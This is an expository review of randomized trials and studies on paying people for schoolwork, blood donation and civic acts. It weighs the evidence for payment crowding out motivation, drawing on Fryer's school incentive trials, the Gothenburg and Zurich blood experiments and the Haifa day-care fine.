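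In Dallas, second graders chose books from their school's shelves and earned $2 for each one if they scored at least 80% on a short computer quiz. They could earn money for up to 20 books a semester and had one try at each quiz. In New York, fourth graders took ten tests during the year and earned $5 for finishing each one and up to $25 for a perfect score. Seventh graders earned twice as much. In Chicago, ninth graders earned $50 for an A, $35 for a B and $20 for a C in each of five courses every five weeks. Students who failed a course received none of that period's money until they made up the course, and the program held back half of all earnings until they graduated from high school.

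Fryer judged the programs mainly by the districts' standard tests, for which students were not paid. A gain on those tests would suggest that students had learned more, and not just done what they were paid to do.

| | Dallas, grade 2 | New York, grade 4 | New York, grade 7 | Chicago, grade 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for | Books read | Test scores | Test scores | Course grades |
| Average earned in the year | $13.81 | $139.43 | $231.55 | $695.61 |
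| Effect on reading scores | 0.012σ (0.069) | −0.026σ (0.034) | 0.004σ (0.017) | −0.006σ (0.028) |
| Effect on math scores | 0.079σ (0.086) | 0.062σ (0.047) | −0.031σ (0.037) | −0.010σ (0.023) |

Each effect is the difference between the paid and unpaid schools, with its standard error in brackets. The true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so paying for books in Dallas could have lowered reading scores by as much as 0.13σ or raised them by as much as 0.15σ. None of the eight estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero.

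The payments also did little to improve the outcomes they rewarded. Grade averages in Chicago rose by 0.093σ, and students earned credits worth about half a course more than the control group, but both gains were on the edge of statistical significance. In New York, the paid seventh graders scored 0.115σ below the control group on the last math test that earned them money. That difference was statistically significant, and Fryer called it surprising but offered no explanation. In Dallas, nobody counted the books that children in the control schools read, so the trial can't show whether the payment led to any additional reading.

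The zero average effect on reading in Dallas combines different results for two groups. Students who took the test in English gained 0.173σ (standard error 0.069), enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. Students in bilingual classes, who took the test in Spanish, lost 0.118σ (0.104), an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The bilingual students read more books on average than the others (15.3 against 9.9), but 6.4 of those books were in English, although their schools taught mostly in Spanish. Fryer suspects that the English books displaced some of the Spanish that the test measured, especially for the weakest students. He calls this crowding out, but he means that one language displaced another, which does not imply that the children lost interest in reading.

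Fryer checked for a loss of interest with the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, a questionnaire in which students rated seven statements, such as "this activity was fun to do", from "not at all true" to "very true". Across the three cities, paid students scored 0.017 lower than unpaid ones, a negligible difference. The comparison is weak, though. In New York, 58% of the questionnaires came back from the paid schools but only 27% from the control schools, and in Chicago fewer than 40% came back from either group. Students who have lost interest in school may be the least likely to respond. In the studies that Deci and colleagues combined, questionnaires also showed less harm than free-time behavior did. Fryer adds that payments which barely changed behavior may be a poor test of whether payment harms motivation.

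He is also open about the trials' limited size. He designed them to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15σ, so they could easily have missed a smaller gain, or a loss of 0.1σ. Much smaller gains would still have been worth the money because the programs cost so little per student. In Chicago, he calculates, a gain of 0.016σ would have earned a 5% return.

### Paying for effort or for results

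Many people remember these trials for a different conclusion, that schools should pay students for inputs, such as reading a book or coming to class, and not for outputs, such as test scores. That conclusion comes from Fryer's 2010 working paper of the same title, which he published a year before the article.

The article reports zero overall because of two changes from the working paper. First, it left out a fourth city, Washington, where middle schools paid students for attendance, good behavior, homework and similar things. Fryer later published those results with two co-authors. Second, the article combined the English and Spanish tests in Dallas in its main estimate, so the gain in English and the loss in Spanish canceled out. The working paper had reported the two tests separately and emphasized the gain of 0.180σ in English reading comprehension. The article kept the idea about inputs,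 but only in a discussion that Fryer labeled speculative.

The evidence for the idea was thin even in 2010. The What Works Clearinghouse (2010), a US Department of Education service that reviews research, judged in its *WWC Quick Review* that the study met its standards. But it counted only two statistically significant effects among the six reading results in Dallas, a gain for English speakers and a loss for Spanish speakers, and none in the other cities. The Washington result also depended heavily on statistical adjustment. The difference in reading scores rose from −0.041σ to +0.152σ once Fryer controlled for earlier scores and other differences between the schools. He called this troubling. The lottery had by chance produced two groups of schools that differed in size and in their share of minority students.

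No city tried both kinds of payment, so different results from paying for inputs, such as reading, and outputs, such as grades, could also come from differences in city, age or the amount paid. A fair test would randomly offer students in the same city and grade money either for reading or for their reading scores.

Still, there is good reason to think the idea might be true. Researchers followed twelve New York students and their families and observed ten classrooms. The students were excited about the money. When one school asked its students to propose a new school law, they voted almost unanimously to take the paid tests every day. But when the researchers asked students after each test how they could earn more next time, the students talked about reading the questions more carefully or not racing to finish. None mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help.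 A student in Chicago, asked why she had not tried such things, answered, "I never thought about it." Nearly every student knows how to finish a book, but a student who doesn't know how to raise a test score can't respond to a payment for raising it.

Fryer lists other explanations that fit equally well. Students may know what to do but lack the self-control to do it for a reward weeks away. They may need a good teacher or a helpful parent as well as effort. Or they may think test scores depend so much on luck that extra work isn't worth it.

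### Washington and Houston

*Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2016) reports the full Washington trial, including a second year of payments, and compares it with one in Houston. All but one of Washington's 35 schools with middle grades signed up, and a lottery chose 17 of them to pay their students. Students could earn up to $1,500 a year for five things, including attendance, good behavior and, in many schools, homework or wearing a uniform. On average they received $533 in the first year and $698 in the second. Michelle Rhee, who ran the city's schools, asked for generous payments because she wanted to compete financially with local gangs.

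Paid students in Washington were 28% less likely to commit a behavioral offense and 13.5% more likely to report that they did most or all of their homework. Their reading and math scores rose by about 0.15σ and 0.14σ per year of payment, the largest gains in Fryer's American trials. But the standard errors first reported for these gains, 0.020σ, are too small because they ignore similarities among students in the same school. When Fryer and colleagues accounted for these similarities, the standard errors tripled or quadrupled. The first-year gains remained statistically significant, but the two-year average was just short of significance.

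In Houston, 25 schools paid fifth graders $2 for each math objective they mastered in a practice program, and another 25 used the program without payments. Parents in the paid schools also received $2 for each objective their child mastered and $20 for each meeting with the teacher, and teachers could earn bonuses. Students in the paid schools mastered two and a half times as many objectives as those in the unpaid schools, so they would have mastered about two-fifths of those objectives without any money.

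The Houston team also raised the payment without warning. Students mastered 2.32 objectives a week at $2 per objective, 2.81 at $4, and 5.79 at $6. The $6 rate lasted only a week, and students knew it was temporary, so some may have done the following weeks' work early.

This was the strongest response to payment in any of the trials, but students learned little more overall. Scores on the state math test rose by 0.076σ. On a national test, math scores did not change, and scores fell by 0.044σ in reading, 0.085σ in science and 0.055σ in social studies. The losses were among the weakest students. They mastered more objectives but did no better in math, and their combined scores in the other subjects fell by 0.109σ. The best students gained 0.18σ in math and did not lose ground in other subjects. Only about two-thirds of the practice program's objectives matched anything in the state's math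 standards, which helps to explain why so much practice raised math scores so little.

Fryer and colleagues conclude that students treat subjects as substitutes, spending less time on one when they spend more on another. Washington avoided this problem by paying for several things at once. The comparison is again between two cities, with students of different ages and different program rules. Most of Houston's average effects on test scores also become statistically insignificant after accounting for students sharing schools, though the losses among the weakest students are more robust.

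The questionnaire on intrinsic motivation showed no change in Houston and a gain of 0.075σ in Washington. The Washington gain disappears if the researchers assume the worst about the missing questionnaires. Even so, there is no sign in either city that students came to dislike the work.

### Reading that children would have done anyway

Stephen Krashen, a scholar of language and literacy, criticized the Dallas result in comments published on the teacher Larry Ferlazzo's blog. Krashen argued that second graders are often not yet independent readers and that the average payment of $13.81 meant they passed quizzes on fewer than seven books all year. His main objection was that the trial compared children who had quizzes and money with children who had neither. Giving children good books and time to read might have worked as well or better.

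Krashen's first number is probably too low, through no fault of his. Fryer also reports that the paid students read twelve books on average. The program paid out $42,800, or roughly $23 for each student in the paid schools, which is enough for eleven or twelve books. Fryer's figures conflict, and the total payout fits the larger one better. Fryer can point to two earlier trials in which the quiz software alone had no clear effect, but he did not compare paid reading with a generous supply of books, so Krashen's main objection stands.

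Guryan, Kim and Park (2015), in *Motivation and Incentives in Education*, did make that comparison in a summer reading trial with children entering fourth and fifth grade from nine schools in the northeastern United States. A lottery within each classroom divided the children into three equal groups. One group received ten books by mail over the summer, one a week, with a postcard to return after reading each. Another received the same books and postcards, and also earned points for each book they finished, worth about $5 toward prizes such as art sets, sports equipment or a scooter. The control group received its books in the fall.

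The control group read 4.3 books over the summer. Children who were mailed books without prizes read about 5.5, and children who could also win prizes read about 6.3, so mailing the books added more reading than the prizes did. The prizes raised the number of mailed books that children read from 3.1 to 4.4, but they raised the total by only 0.8, which was not statistically significant. About half of the extra paid reading replaced other books that the children would have read. If every mailed book earned its points, the program offered $22 in prizes per child, or almost $28 per additional book.

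Before the summer, Guryan and colleagues had also asked each child how much they liked to read. Keen readers responded to the prizes at least as strongly as reluctant ones, and much more strongly among children whose books suited their reading level. Theories of crowding out predict that keen readers have the most to lose from a prize, so the trial gives no support to crowding out while the prizes were on offer. It did not measure how much the children read for pleasure afterward, which is when the theories predict the harm.

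The prizes went disproportionately to children who already liked reading, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use payment to reach unmotivated people. Average reading scores did not improve, with or without prizes, although keen readers with suitable books made gains. The researchers meant to give every child books at the right level, but they offered too narrow a range, and 88% of the weakest readers got some of the hardest books for their ability.

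Reading can improve comprehension without payment. *Does Reading During the Summer Build Reading Skills?* (Guryan, Kim and Quinn, 2014) reports a trial covering 463 classrooms, in which children who read more books over the summer understood texts better, particularly if they read carefully enough to answer basic questions about each book. That supports Krashen's view that the reading matters more than the reward. It also suggests that the Dallas quizzes, which he thought unnecessary, may have been a useful check on careless reading.

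### The size and timing of the reward

The results may have been weak partly because the rewards came too late. *The Behavioralist Goes to School* (Levitt, List and colleagues, 2016) reports five rounds of trials with more than 5,700 students in and around Chicago, from second to tenth grade. Just before a routine computer test, the person in charge offered a reward to anyone who beat their previous score. The students had no time to study, so any gain had to come from trying harder during the test.

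An offer of $20, paid as soon as the test ended, raised scores by about 0.07σ to 0.09σ. An offer of $10 had no effect overall. Among younger children, a trophy that cost about $3 raised scores almost as much as the $20. When students received the $20 before the test and had to return it if they did not improve, scores rose by 0.12σ to 0.15σ, but the difference from the ordinary $20 offer was not statistically significant. The same rewards had no effect when students had to wait a month for them.

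The last and largest of the five rounds found almost no effect, even for immediate rewards, and Levitt and colleagues have no convincing explanation. Their average estimate is therefore less certain than its standard error suggests. The trials also bear on every study that uses test scores to measure learning. High school students' scores rose within minutes by the equivalent of about five months of schooling, so payment can raise scores without any learning, and a low score may mean only that the student saw no reason to try.

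Larger sums have not reliably produced larger effects. In Israel, Joshua Angrist and Victor Lavy evaluated a program in 40 schools where few students earned the *Bagrut*, the certificate for passing the national school-leaving exams. The program offered final-year students about $1,500 for earning it. Fryer, who reviews the trial, describes the results as positive but statistically insignificant for the full sample, and girls gained more. At a Canadian university, students could earn up to $5,000, as much as a year's tuition, for keeping a B average. At the University of Amsterdam, first-year students could earn 681 euros for completing all their courses on time. The effects in both university trials were small and insignificant.

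All three programs paid for results at the end of a long stretch of work, so they don't show what large payments for attendance or for finishing a module would do. But they weaken the idea that Fryer's programs failed only because the payments were small.

### After the payments stopped

Fryer found that a year after the Dallas payments ended, the paid English-speaking students still scored 0.088σ (0.080) higher in reading than their control group. This was about half the original gain and no longer statistically significant. The paid students who took the Spanish test scored about the same as their control group. The gain probably faded, as gains from smaller classes and preschool programs often do, but the children did not end up worse off.

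Levitt and colleagues likewise found little effect on later tests after the rewards ended. They found only suggestive evidence that the $10 offer lowered scores on other, unrewarded tests, which would fit the view that a small payment is worse than none.

Two years after the payments ended, the weakest Houston students' combined scores in the unpaid subjects were still 0.135σ (0.059) below those of similar students in the control schools, and they had gained nothing in math. The best students were 0.331σ ahead in math. A child who spent fifth grade on math exercises may have missed reading that later lessons relied on, which would explain the lasting loss without any change in motivation. Fryer and colleagues see the loss as a possible long-run effect of shifting effort.

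The clearest case of damage to motivation comes from India, where Sujata Visaria and colleagues (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Rewards for Student Attendance*, offered children in informal schools in urban slums a reward for attending a target number of days. Average attendance rose while the offer lasted. After it ended, children who had attended regularly before the trial kept attending as before, but those who had attended least came to school less often than similar children who had never had the offer. Their test scores also fell, and they reported less interest in their schoolwork and less confidence in their ability. These children may have taken their failure to earn the reward as a sign that they were not good at school, since a reward that simply spoiled enjoyment should have harmed the keenest children most.

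Competition for a reward can discourage people even while the reward is on offer. In *When Student Incentives Do Not Work*, James Berry, Hyuncheol Bryant Kim and Hyuk Harry Son (2022) tested scholarships for primary school students in Malawi. A scholarship for the top scorers overall lowered test scores and motivation to study, especially among students with little chance of winning, but a scholarship for the top scorers within groups of similar ability did not. But in Kenya, a scholarship for the top 15% of girls raised girls' scores by 0.19σ and those of boys, who could not win it, by 0.08σ.

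Most of these trials found that payment had little effect, rather than that it did harm. Where it did harm, the cause was usually something other than lost enjoyment. Students in Houston neglected unpaid subjects, and students in Malawi gave up on a prize they could not win. Only the Indian trial found both a fall in the activity after the reward ended and a fall in interest. Still, a small gain, such as the rise in Chicago's grades, could hide partial crowding out.

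### From schoolchildren to adults

The payments in most of these trials were small, and no one lived on them. A Dallas second grader could earn at most $80 in a year, and the Chicago ninth graders averaged less than $60 a month. The price effect was stronger when the Houston price rose to $6, and it should be far stronger when a payment is most of what a person lives on. People will rarely refuse to take part in that case. The weak effects on schoolchildren are therefore a poor guide to how many adults would enroll in a course to keep their income.

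Children are also more impatient than most adults. Levitt and colleagues would have to assume that students discount the future at more than 800% a year to explain why a $20 reward had no effect when it was delayed by a month. Adults routinely work for monthly pay, so a delay that made rewards ineffective for ten-year-olds would not necessarily make them ineffective for adults.

Motivation is harder to compare between schoolchildren and adults. Children have to attend school whether or not anyone pays them, and they already work under grades and deadlines, so a payment takes away little freedom. An adult who chose to study history at night has more to lose if an official starts to check her attendance. The school trials can't show whether those checks would reduce her motivation. Apart from summer reading, the trials involved little that people had freely taken up, and nobody in them worked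 for someone else's benefit.

The findings about effort carry over better because they depend less on age. An unemployed driver may know no better than a New York fourth grader how to pass an exam in a new subject. A supplement for passing would mostly reward people who would have passed anyway, while a supplement for attending classes or finishing assignments would pay for things the driver knows how to do. But attending classes doesn't guarantee learning, and the Houston students show that people can meet a target and still learn little.

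Adults who are paid for one kind of course may also neglect unpaid study, care or volunteering, as the Houston students neglected reading and science. Paying for a wide range of activities, as Washington did and as Atkinson proposed, should reduce this problem, but officials would have many more things to check.

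## Paying people to give blood

Blood donors are adults who give up time and some comfort for strangers, so paying them is a closer test of whether pay crowds out volunteering than paying schoolchildren. Blood services also record who came, when, and whether the blood was usable, so researchers can check whether a reward lowers quality and follow donors after the reward ends.

Richard Titmuss's warning against paying blood donors became policy long before anyone tested it properly. In 1975 the World Health Assembly urged governments to build their blood systems on unpaid donation, and in 1997 the World Health Organization recommended that all blood come from unpaid volunteers. By 2006 only 49 of 124 countries surveyed had made this their standard (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013, *Incentivizing Blood Donation*).

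People usually credit Titmuss with predicting that payment would bring in less blood and that the blood would be worse. Niza and colleagues argue that he predicted only the second. They write that his claim about quantity was that each unit would cost more, because paid systems wasted more blood and spent more on administration. Economists have mostly tested the prediction of less blood, since it contradicts the price effect.

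### Fifty kronor in Gothenburg

The most cited evidence that payment reduces the supply of blood is *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, a 2008 article by Mellström and Johannesson about an experiment at Gothenburg University in Sweden. After a nurse gave students a short talk about blood donation, the researchers sent them at random to one of three rooms to fill in a questionnaire. It offered them the health examination that everyone in Sweden must pass before giving blood for the first time. A bus outside would take them to the hospital, and the trip would last about half an hour.

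Students in one room were offered no payment for the examination. In another, students who took it received 50 kronor, about $7. In the third, they could keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity. After Mellström and Johannesson removed existing donors and people who could not give blood, 262 students remained. The table shows how many in each group agreed to the examination.

| | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or charity |
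|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 38 of 89 (43%) | 28 of 85 (33%) | 39 of 88 (44%) |
| Women | 28 of 54 (52%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 26 of 49 (53%) |
| Men | 10 of 35 (29%) | 13 of 35 (37%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |

Neither overall difference is statistically significant. The data are consistent with payment having an effect on acceptance anywhere from a 24 percentage point drop to a 5 point rise. Among women, acceptance fell by almost half when the researchers offered money and recovered fully when they added the charity option, and both changes are significant at the 5% level. Among men, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

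The result for women is fragile. If two more of the 50 women offered cash had said yes, the fall would not have been significant. Mellström and Johannesson did not design the experiment to compare men and women and had no prediction about how the two would differ. When they controlled for the students' field of study, neither the fall among women nor the difference between men's and women's responses was significant at the 5% level.

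The study also probably attracted students who were already interested in blood donation, because the ethics committee insisted that recruits know it was about attitudes to donating. Everyone, including the students in the unpaid room, had received two lottery tickets for attending.

The experiment measured who took a health examination, not who gave blood. Mellström and Johannesson could not follow individual students, but they found that 78% of the people examined at those sessions and approved as donors gave blood within a year, compared with the usual 60% in the county. About three-quarters of the people examined came from the experiment, so most of the students who agreed were probably serious about giving blood.

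The charity option is the most informative part of the design because it added almost nothing to what a student could do with the money. Anyone who received 50 kronor could have given it to charity afterward. Yet 29 of the 39 students who accepted the third offer gave the money away. Mellström and Johannesson think the option helped because it let people show they had not come for the cash. The decision was fairly public, since students who declined left the room while the others stayed to fill in a form and then rode the bus together. None of the students who refused the paid offer cited the payment as a reason, but few people would write on a form that they had wanted to look generous.

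### Lottery tickets and gift cards

The large trials took place at working blood centers, with donors who did not know they were being studied. *Blood Donations and Incentives* (Goette and Stutzer, 2019) reports a trial from the summer of 2006 with the Zurich blood service of the Swiss Red Cross, which had not rewarded these donors before. The service mailed 11,320 previous donors an invitation to a specific appointment. Some received only the standard letter. Others also received a postcard with an appeal about summer shortages, and some cards also offered either a free cholesterol test worth 15 francs or a lottery ticket worth 5 francs. The mailing a donor received depended on the day it was sent. Only one of the four centers offered the lottery ticket, to about a tenth of all the donors invited.

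The lottery ticket raised the share who gave blood by 5.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 46%. The appeal alone added about 1 point, which was not statistically significant, so the ticket caused most of the gain. The cholesterol test had no clear effect.

Goette and Stutzer separated donors by how many of their last four invitations they had accepted. The ticket raised the donation rate by about 8 percentage points, from a baseline of about 30%, among donors who had accepted two or fewer, but had no effect among those who had accepted three or four. These frequent donors could have given more, since many of them still missed appointments.

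Everyone who came to that center received a ticket, so the service paid for many donations it would have had anyway. By the calculation used earlier for volunteers, each additional donation cost about 46 francs' worth of tickets (5 × 51.6 / 5.6). If only infrequent donors had received tickets, the figure would have been about 24 francs, but frequent donors would then have had a reason to skip a few appointments to qualify. A phone call from the same blood service had a larger effect than the tickets, raising turnout by 10 points in a separate study that Goette and Stutzer cite.

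The largest trial took place in the United States. *Will There Be Blood* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) used records from nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives, which Niza and colleagues place in northern Ohio. It combined these with an experiment that offered people $5, $10 or $15 gift cards for food, gasoline or general merchandise if they came to give blood. People who heard about the cards were more likely to donate, and the effect grew with the value of the card.

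### Donations moved from elsewhere

Lacetera and colleagues found that a substantial part of the increase in Ohio came from people who switched from neighboring drives without rewards, and that this switching also grew with the value of the reward. If a gift card brought 20 extra donors to a drive, but 8 of them would otherwise have gone to a drive in the next town, the first town would count 20 more donations while the region gained only 12. Each additional donation would then cost two-thirds more than the first town would calculate from its own records.

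Donors also changed when they gave. *Rewarding Altruism* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2011), an earlier paper on the Ohio experiment, describes a short-term drop in donations right after the offer ended, as some people had given sooner than they otherwise would have. US donors must wait eight weeks between ordinary blood donations, so someone who comes early for a gift card cannot come again at the usual time. A researcher who stopped counting after a month or two could mistake this drop for crowding out.

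People who were offered a reward were also more likely to bring others along, a benefit that a count of invited donors would miss. After allowing for all three effects, Lacetera and colleagues still found a significant increase in total donations. The displacement resembles that among the Houston students who neglected reading for paid math exercises, but a blood service can recover some of the loss by offering the same reward at every drive in a region. This would also mean paying far more people who would have come anyway.

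### After the rewards ended

Titmuss had survey evidence that payment would do lasting damage. After the Soviet Union introduced rewards for donors, only 72% of donors said they would continue if the payments stopped, and only half said they would give as often. But what people say about donating blood has been a poor guide to what they do. Free cholesterol tests, among the most popular rewards in surveys, had almost no effect in the Swiss trial.

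Goette and Stutzer followed their donors for 15 months. People who had been offered a lottery ticket gave slightly more afterward than the comparison group, as if some had formed a habit, but the difference was not statistically significant. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even small declines. Infrequent and frequent donors did not differ significantly after the trial.

One weakness of the comparison is that the center's board insisted on treating all donors alike, so people who had received only the standard letter also got a ticket if they came. Goette and Stutzer treat these people as unaffected, because in laboratory experiments unexpected rewards do no harm. But *Rewarding Altruism* reported that people in Ohio who received a gift card by surprise were later less likely to donate than people who received nothing. If surprise tickets discouraged Swiss donors too, donations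 would have fallen in both groups, and comparing the groups would not have shown the drop.

The Ohio result may not be reliable. The version published in 2014, *Rewarding Volunteers*, reports that the rewards had no long-term effects. The Ohio result is also hard to explain with the theories about announced payments. A donor who thinks of a donation as priceless might be put off by discovering that the Red Cross thanks people with $5, but this is speculation.

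Italy has a longer record with a much larger reward, since its law gives employees a paid day off when they give blood. Among donors entitled to it, annual donations rose by 40%, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*. Lacetera and Macis (2012), in *Time for Blood*, found that donors kept giving more often even after they lost the entitlement. The day off was not assigned at random, so differences between eligible and ineligible donors could account for part of the gain. Still, the continued donations are the opposite of what Deci found with his puzzles.

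### The safety of rewarded blood

Titmuss based his prediction of worse blood on American doctors' reports about donors with infections or drug addictions. Later observational studies supported his prediction. Niza and colleagues cite two reviews that found more transfusion-transmissible viruses in blood from paid donors, and a Lithuanian study in which first-time paid donors gave poorer blood than others. Such studies compare different kinds of people, so they cannot separate the effect of payment from the effects of poverty or ill health among those who accept it, though a hospital cares about the total risk.

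The trials found little harm to blood quality. In Ohio, 0.12% of donations were unusable at sites that advertised gift cards and 0.14% at sites that did not. In Zurich, the lottery ticket had no effect on quality, but the offer of a cholesterol test raised the share of discarded donations by about 1 percentage point. A free medical test may attract people worried about their health.

Most of this evidence concerns people who had given blood before and had already passed the screening. Titmuss was mainly worried about newcomers attracted by the money, whom the Ohio and Zurich trials did not study. Organizers also usually gave the rewards to everyone who came, including people the staff turned away, so a person with hepatitis had no financial reason to lie about it, but would have one if organizers paid only for successful donations.

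### Two reviews, two conclusions

In 2013 two teams reviewed this research and disagreed. Niza and colleagues concluded that rewards had no effect on the likelihood of donating. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim concluded in the journal *Science* that rewards usually increase donations without making the blood less safe, and that guidelines against any economic reward should be reconsidered.

Niza and colleagues searched for published randomized studies up to December 2011 and found seven. They could not get usable data for two of them, including the Swiss lottery trial, and combined the other five.

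| Location, year published | Reward | People compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US college campus, 1985 | Coupons and a raffle | 80 | No record of actual donations |
| San Francisco and Arizona, 2006 | T-shirt | 6,919 | Second and third donations within six months |
| Gothenburg, 2008 | 50 kronor | 174 | Agreeing to a health examination |
| Zurich, 2009 | Cholesterol test | 2,125 | First donation |
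| Northern Ohio, 2012 | $5 gift card | 28,693 | Donation |

In the combined results, the odds of donating were 1.22 times as high with a reward as without one (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.63). If 10% of people would give blood unrewarded, about 12% would with a reward, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 15%. The analysis did not detect an effect, which is weaker than evidence that there is none, but Niza and colleagues count it as support for Titmuss's view that paying donors is inefficient.

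Their method also gave small studies a lot of weight. When studies disagree, the standard technique for combining them weights them more equally, so a study of 80 students on a campus can offset one of thousands of donors in Ohio. Using the result for the $15 card instead of the $5 card raised the combined odds ratio to 1.85, but it widened the interval further, to 0.83–4.11, because the Ohio result was then further from the others.

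Niza and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.14 for the Gothenburg study, the only one that paid cash. This also looks wrong, because the published counts give 0.66. Correcting it would lower the combined estimate somewhat and make the studies' results differ more.

The *Science* review included only studies of actual donations by people who did not know they were in a study. These people were ordinary donors or, in some cases, people who had not given before. Mario Macis, one of the review's three authors, writes on the World Bank's Development Impact blog that they found suitable studies in Switzerland, Italy, the United States and Argentina. The review excluded the Gothenburg study because the students knew about it and the outcome was an examination rather than a donation. It included observational studies such as the one on Italy's day off, which Niza and colleagues excluded because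 the reward was not randomly assigned. Of the 19 rewards, all but the cholesterol test increased donations.

Macis also gives reasons for rejecting two older experiments. One, from 1973, found that payment made previous donors less likely to give and new ones more likely, as crowding out predicts. But the researcher had mentioned compensation when recruiting people, which may have affected who took part. The other, the campus study of 80 students, found large gains, so the rule removed evidence for rewards as well as against them.

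The count of 18 successes out of 19 does not show how large the gains were, and a single trial can supply several of the rewards counted. Macis lists T-shirts among the rewards that worked but does not mention the trial in San Francisco and Arizona, where they did not work. He also says the studies found no sign of a change in the usability of the blood, although the Swiss trial he cites found more discarded blood among people offered a cholesterol test. The reviewers were also partly judging their own work.

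The *Science* review has the better evidence on whether small rewards bring in more blood, because its largest studies observed actual donations. Niza and colleagues' confidence interval easily includes such a gain. Neither review found that rewards reduce the supply, so the claim that payment drives donors away depends mainly on the result for women in the Gothenburg experiment.

### Which kinds of crowding out the trials support

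The loss of interest that Deci described should appear after a reward ends and be greatest among keen donors. The Swiss, Italian and Ohio studies followed donors long enough to detect it and found no lasting decline, apart from the doubtful result on surprise gifts. Frequent Swiss donors did not respond to the lottery ticket while it was offered, perhaps because a loss of motivation canceled the price effect. They may equally miss donations only because of illness, travel or work, which a 5-franc ticket will not change.

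The idea that people take payment as a sign that giving blood is unpleasant also fits the evidence poorly. People who have given blood before know what it feels like and learn nothing from the offer of a gift card. The students in Gothenburg were new to it and might have inferred from the payment that the examination was unpleasant. But those with the charity option had the same reason to think so, and they accepted as often as the unpaid students.

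Worry about looking greedy explains the Gothenburg result better. The students decided in front of one another, and the option to give the money to charity removed that worry. In Zurich the offers arrived by post and donors came to a medical center on their own, so few people could have known who came for a ticket. That would explain why cash put some people off in Sweden while a lottery ticket attracted people in Switzerland. But the two trials also differed in country, kind of reward and whether people had given blood before, and no experiment has shown which difference mattered.

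The charity option also fits the idea that payment turns a duty into a purchase, since a student who donates the money is still giving a gift. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from concern about image. Some evidence for the purchase explanation comes from a survey of 467 blood donors in an Italian town, in which donors said they would stop giving if they received 10 euros in cash but not if they received a voucher of the same value. The Red Cross in the United States does not offer cash for blood, and most of the successful rewards elsewhere could also be seen as a thank-you.

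### Regular payments and paid plasma

Income support would go regularly to people who need the money. *Money and Blood Donation* (2013) quotes passages from the *Science* review acknowledging that its evidence reveals little about such payments. The rewards in the review were one-time or occasional, organizers presented them as gifts, and the evidence came from wealthy countries. Occasional rewards are useful to a blood service because it can save them for a winter shortage. Goette and Stutzer likewise warn against using their results to justify permanent payment, because donors might come to think that the service is no longer charitable.

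Italy's day off is a partial exception, since the law makes it permanent and it is worth far more than a T-shirt. But employees who take it still rely on their wages, not on giving blood, to pay the rent.

Plasma, the liquid part of blood, is the donation that comes closest to providing a regular income. American companies pay for it, and US rules allow a person to give it twice a week, much more often than whole blood. Manufacturers can destroy viruses when they process plasma, which reduces the infection risk that worried Titmuss. People who sell plasma every week do so to supplement their earnings, so a fall in their altruism would probably not noticeably reduce the supply.

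Goette and Stutzer cite a survey which found that whole-blood donors were more public-spirited than paid plasma donors overall, but no more so than the plasma donors who said they would continue without pay. This suggests that payment mostly adds people with other motives to those who would have given anyway. But the survey was taken after the payments began, so it cannot rule out that some of the paid donors were once willing to give for free.

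## Paying for voting, volunteering and other civic acts

The warning that payment can backfire rests more on four studies from the 1990s than on research into blood donation. Two were experiments, with parents at day-care centers and students collecting for charity, and two were surveys, of neighbors of a proposed nuclear waste site and volunteers in Switzerland. Researchers have since run larger trials on voting, taxes and vaccination, and used tax records to follow thousands of paid volunteers.

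### The studies behind the warning

Parents at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. When they were late, a teacher waited with the child, and the contract mentioned no penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late pickups at these centers for 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centers chosen at random began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for delays of ten minutes or more. Twelve weeks later, they dropped the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late pickups per center each week.

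| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Ten centers is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Lateness rose more at every center with a fine than at any center without one. If the fine had made no difference, a random draw would have had a 1 in 210 chance of picking the six centers where lateness rose most.

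The reason lateness rose is less clear. The usual explanation is that parents stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for the extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer one that does not involve guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and the center might have expelled their child. The fine led them to think that the worst they could expect was a charge of 10 shekels, less than a babysitter earned in an hour. They still believed this after the fine ended, so they kept coming late. If this is what happened, the study has little bearing on conditional payments, because offering to pay volunteers does not teach anyone that the penalty for misbehaving is small.

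Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed outcomes. Online survey respondents who imagined themselves as the parents expected to be late less often with a fine, and went back to their earlier answers when it was removed. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance for a task and let them break the agreement, though breaking it left a partner with extra work. A fine payable to the partner did not change average performance, because people who had scored as generous on a separate measure did the task less often and more selfish people did it more often. When the fine went to the experimenter, so that it no longer looked like compensation for the partner, the generous people did the task more often.

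A fine for late pickups worked better in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, than in Haifa. The city began charging late parents at its 32 after-school centers in January 2013, and late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, credit the way the city designed and introduced the fine. Officials developed it with parents, explained that lateness caused trouble for staff, and scaled it to the length of the delay and the family's income. They could also exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think that a fine was the worst that could happen. The study has no control group, however, so something else that changed in 2013 could explain part of the fall. Lateness was also already rare, at about 0.6% of pickups.

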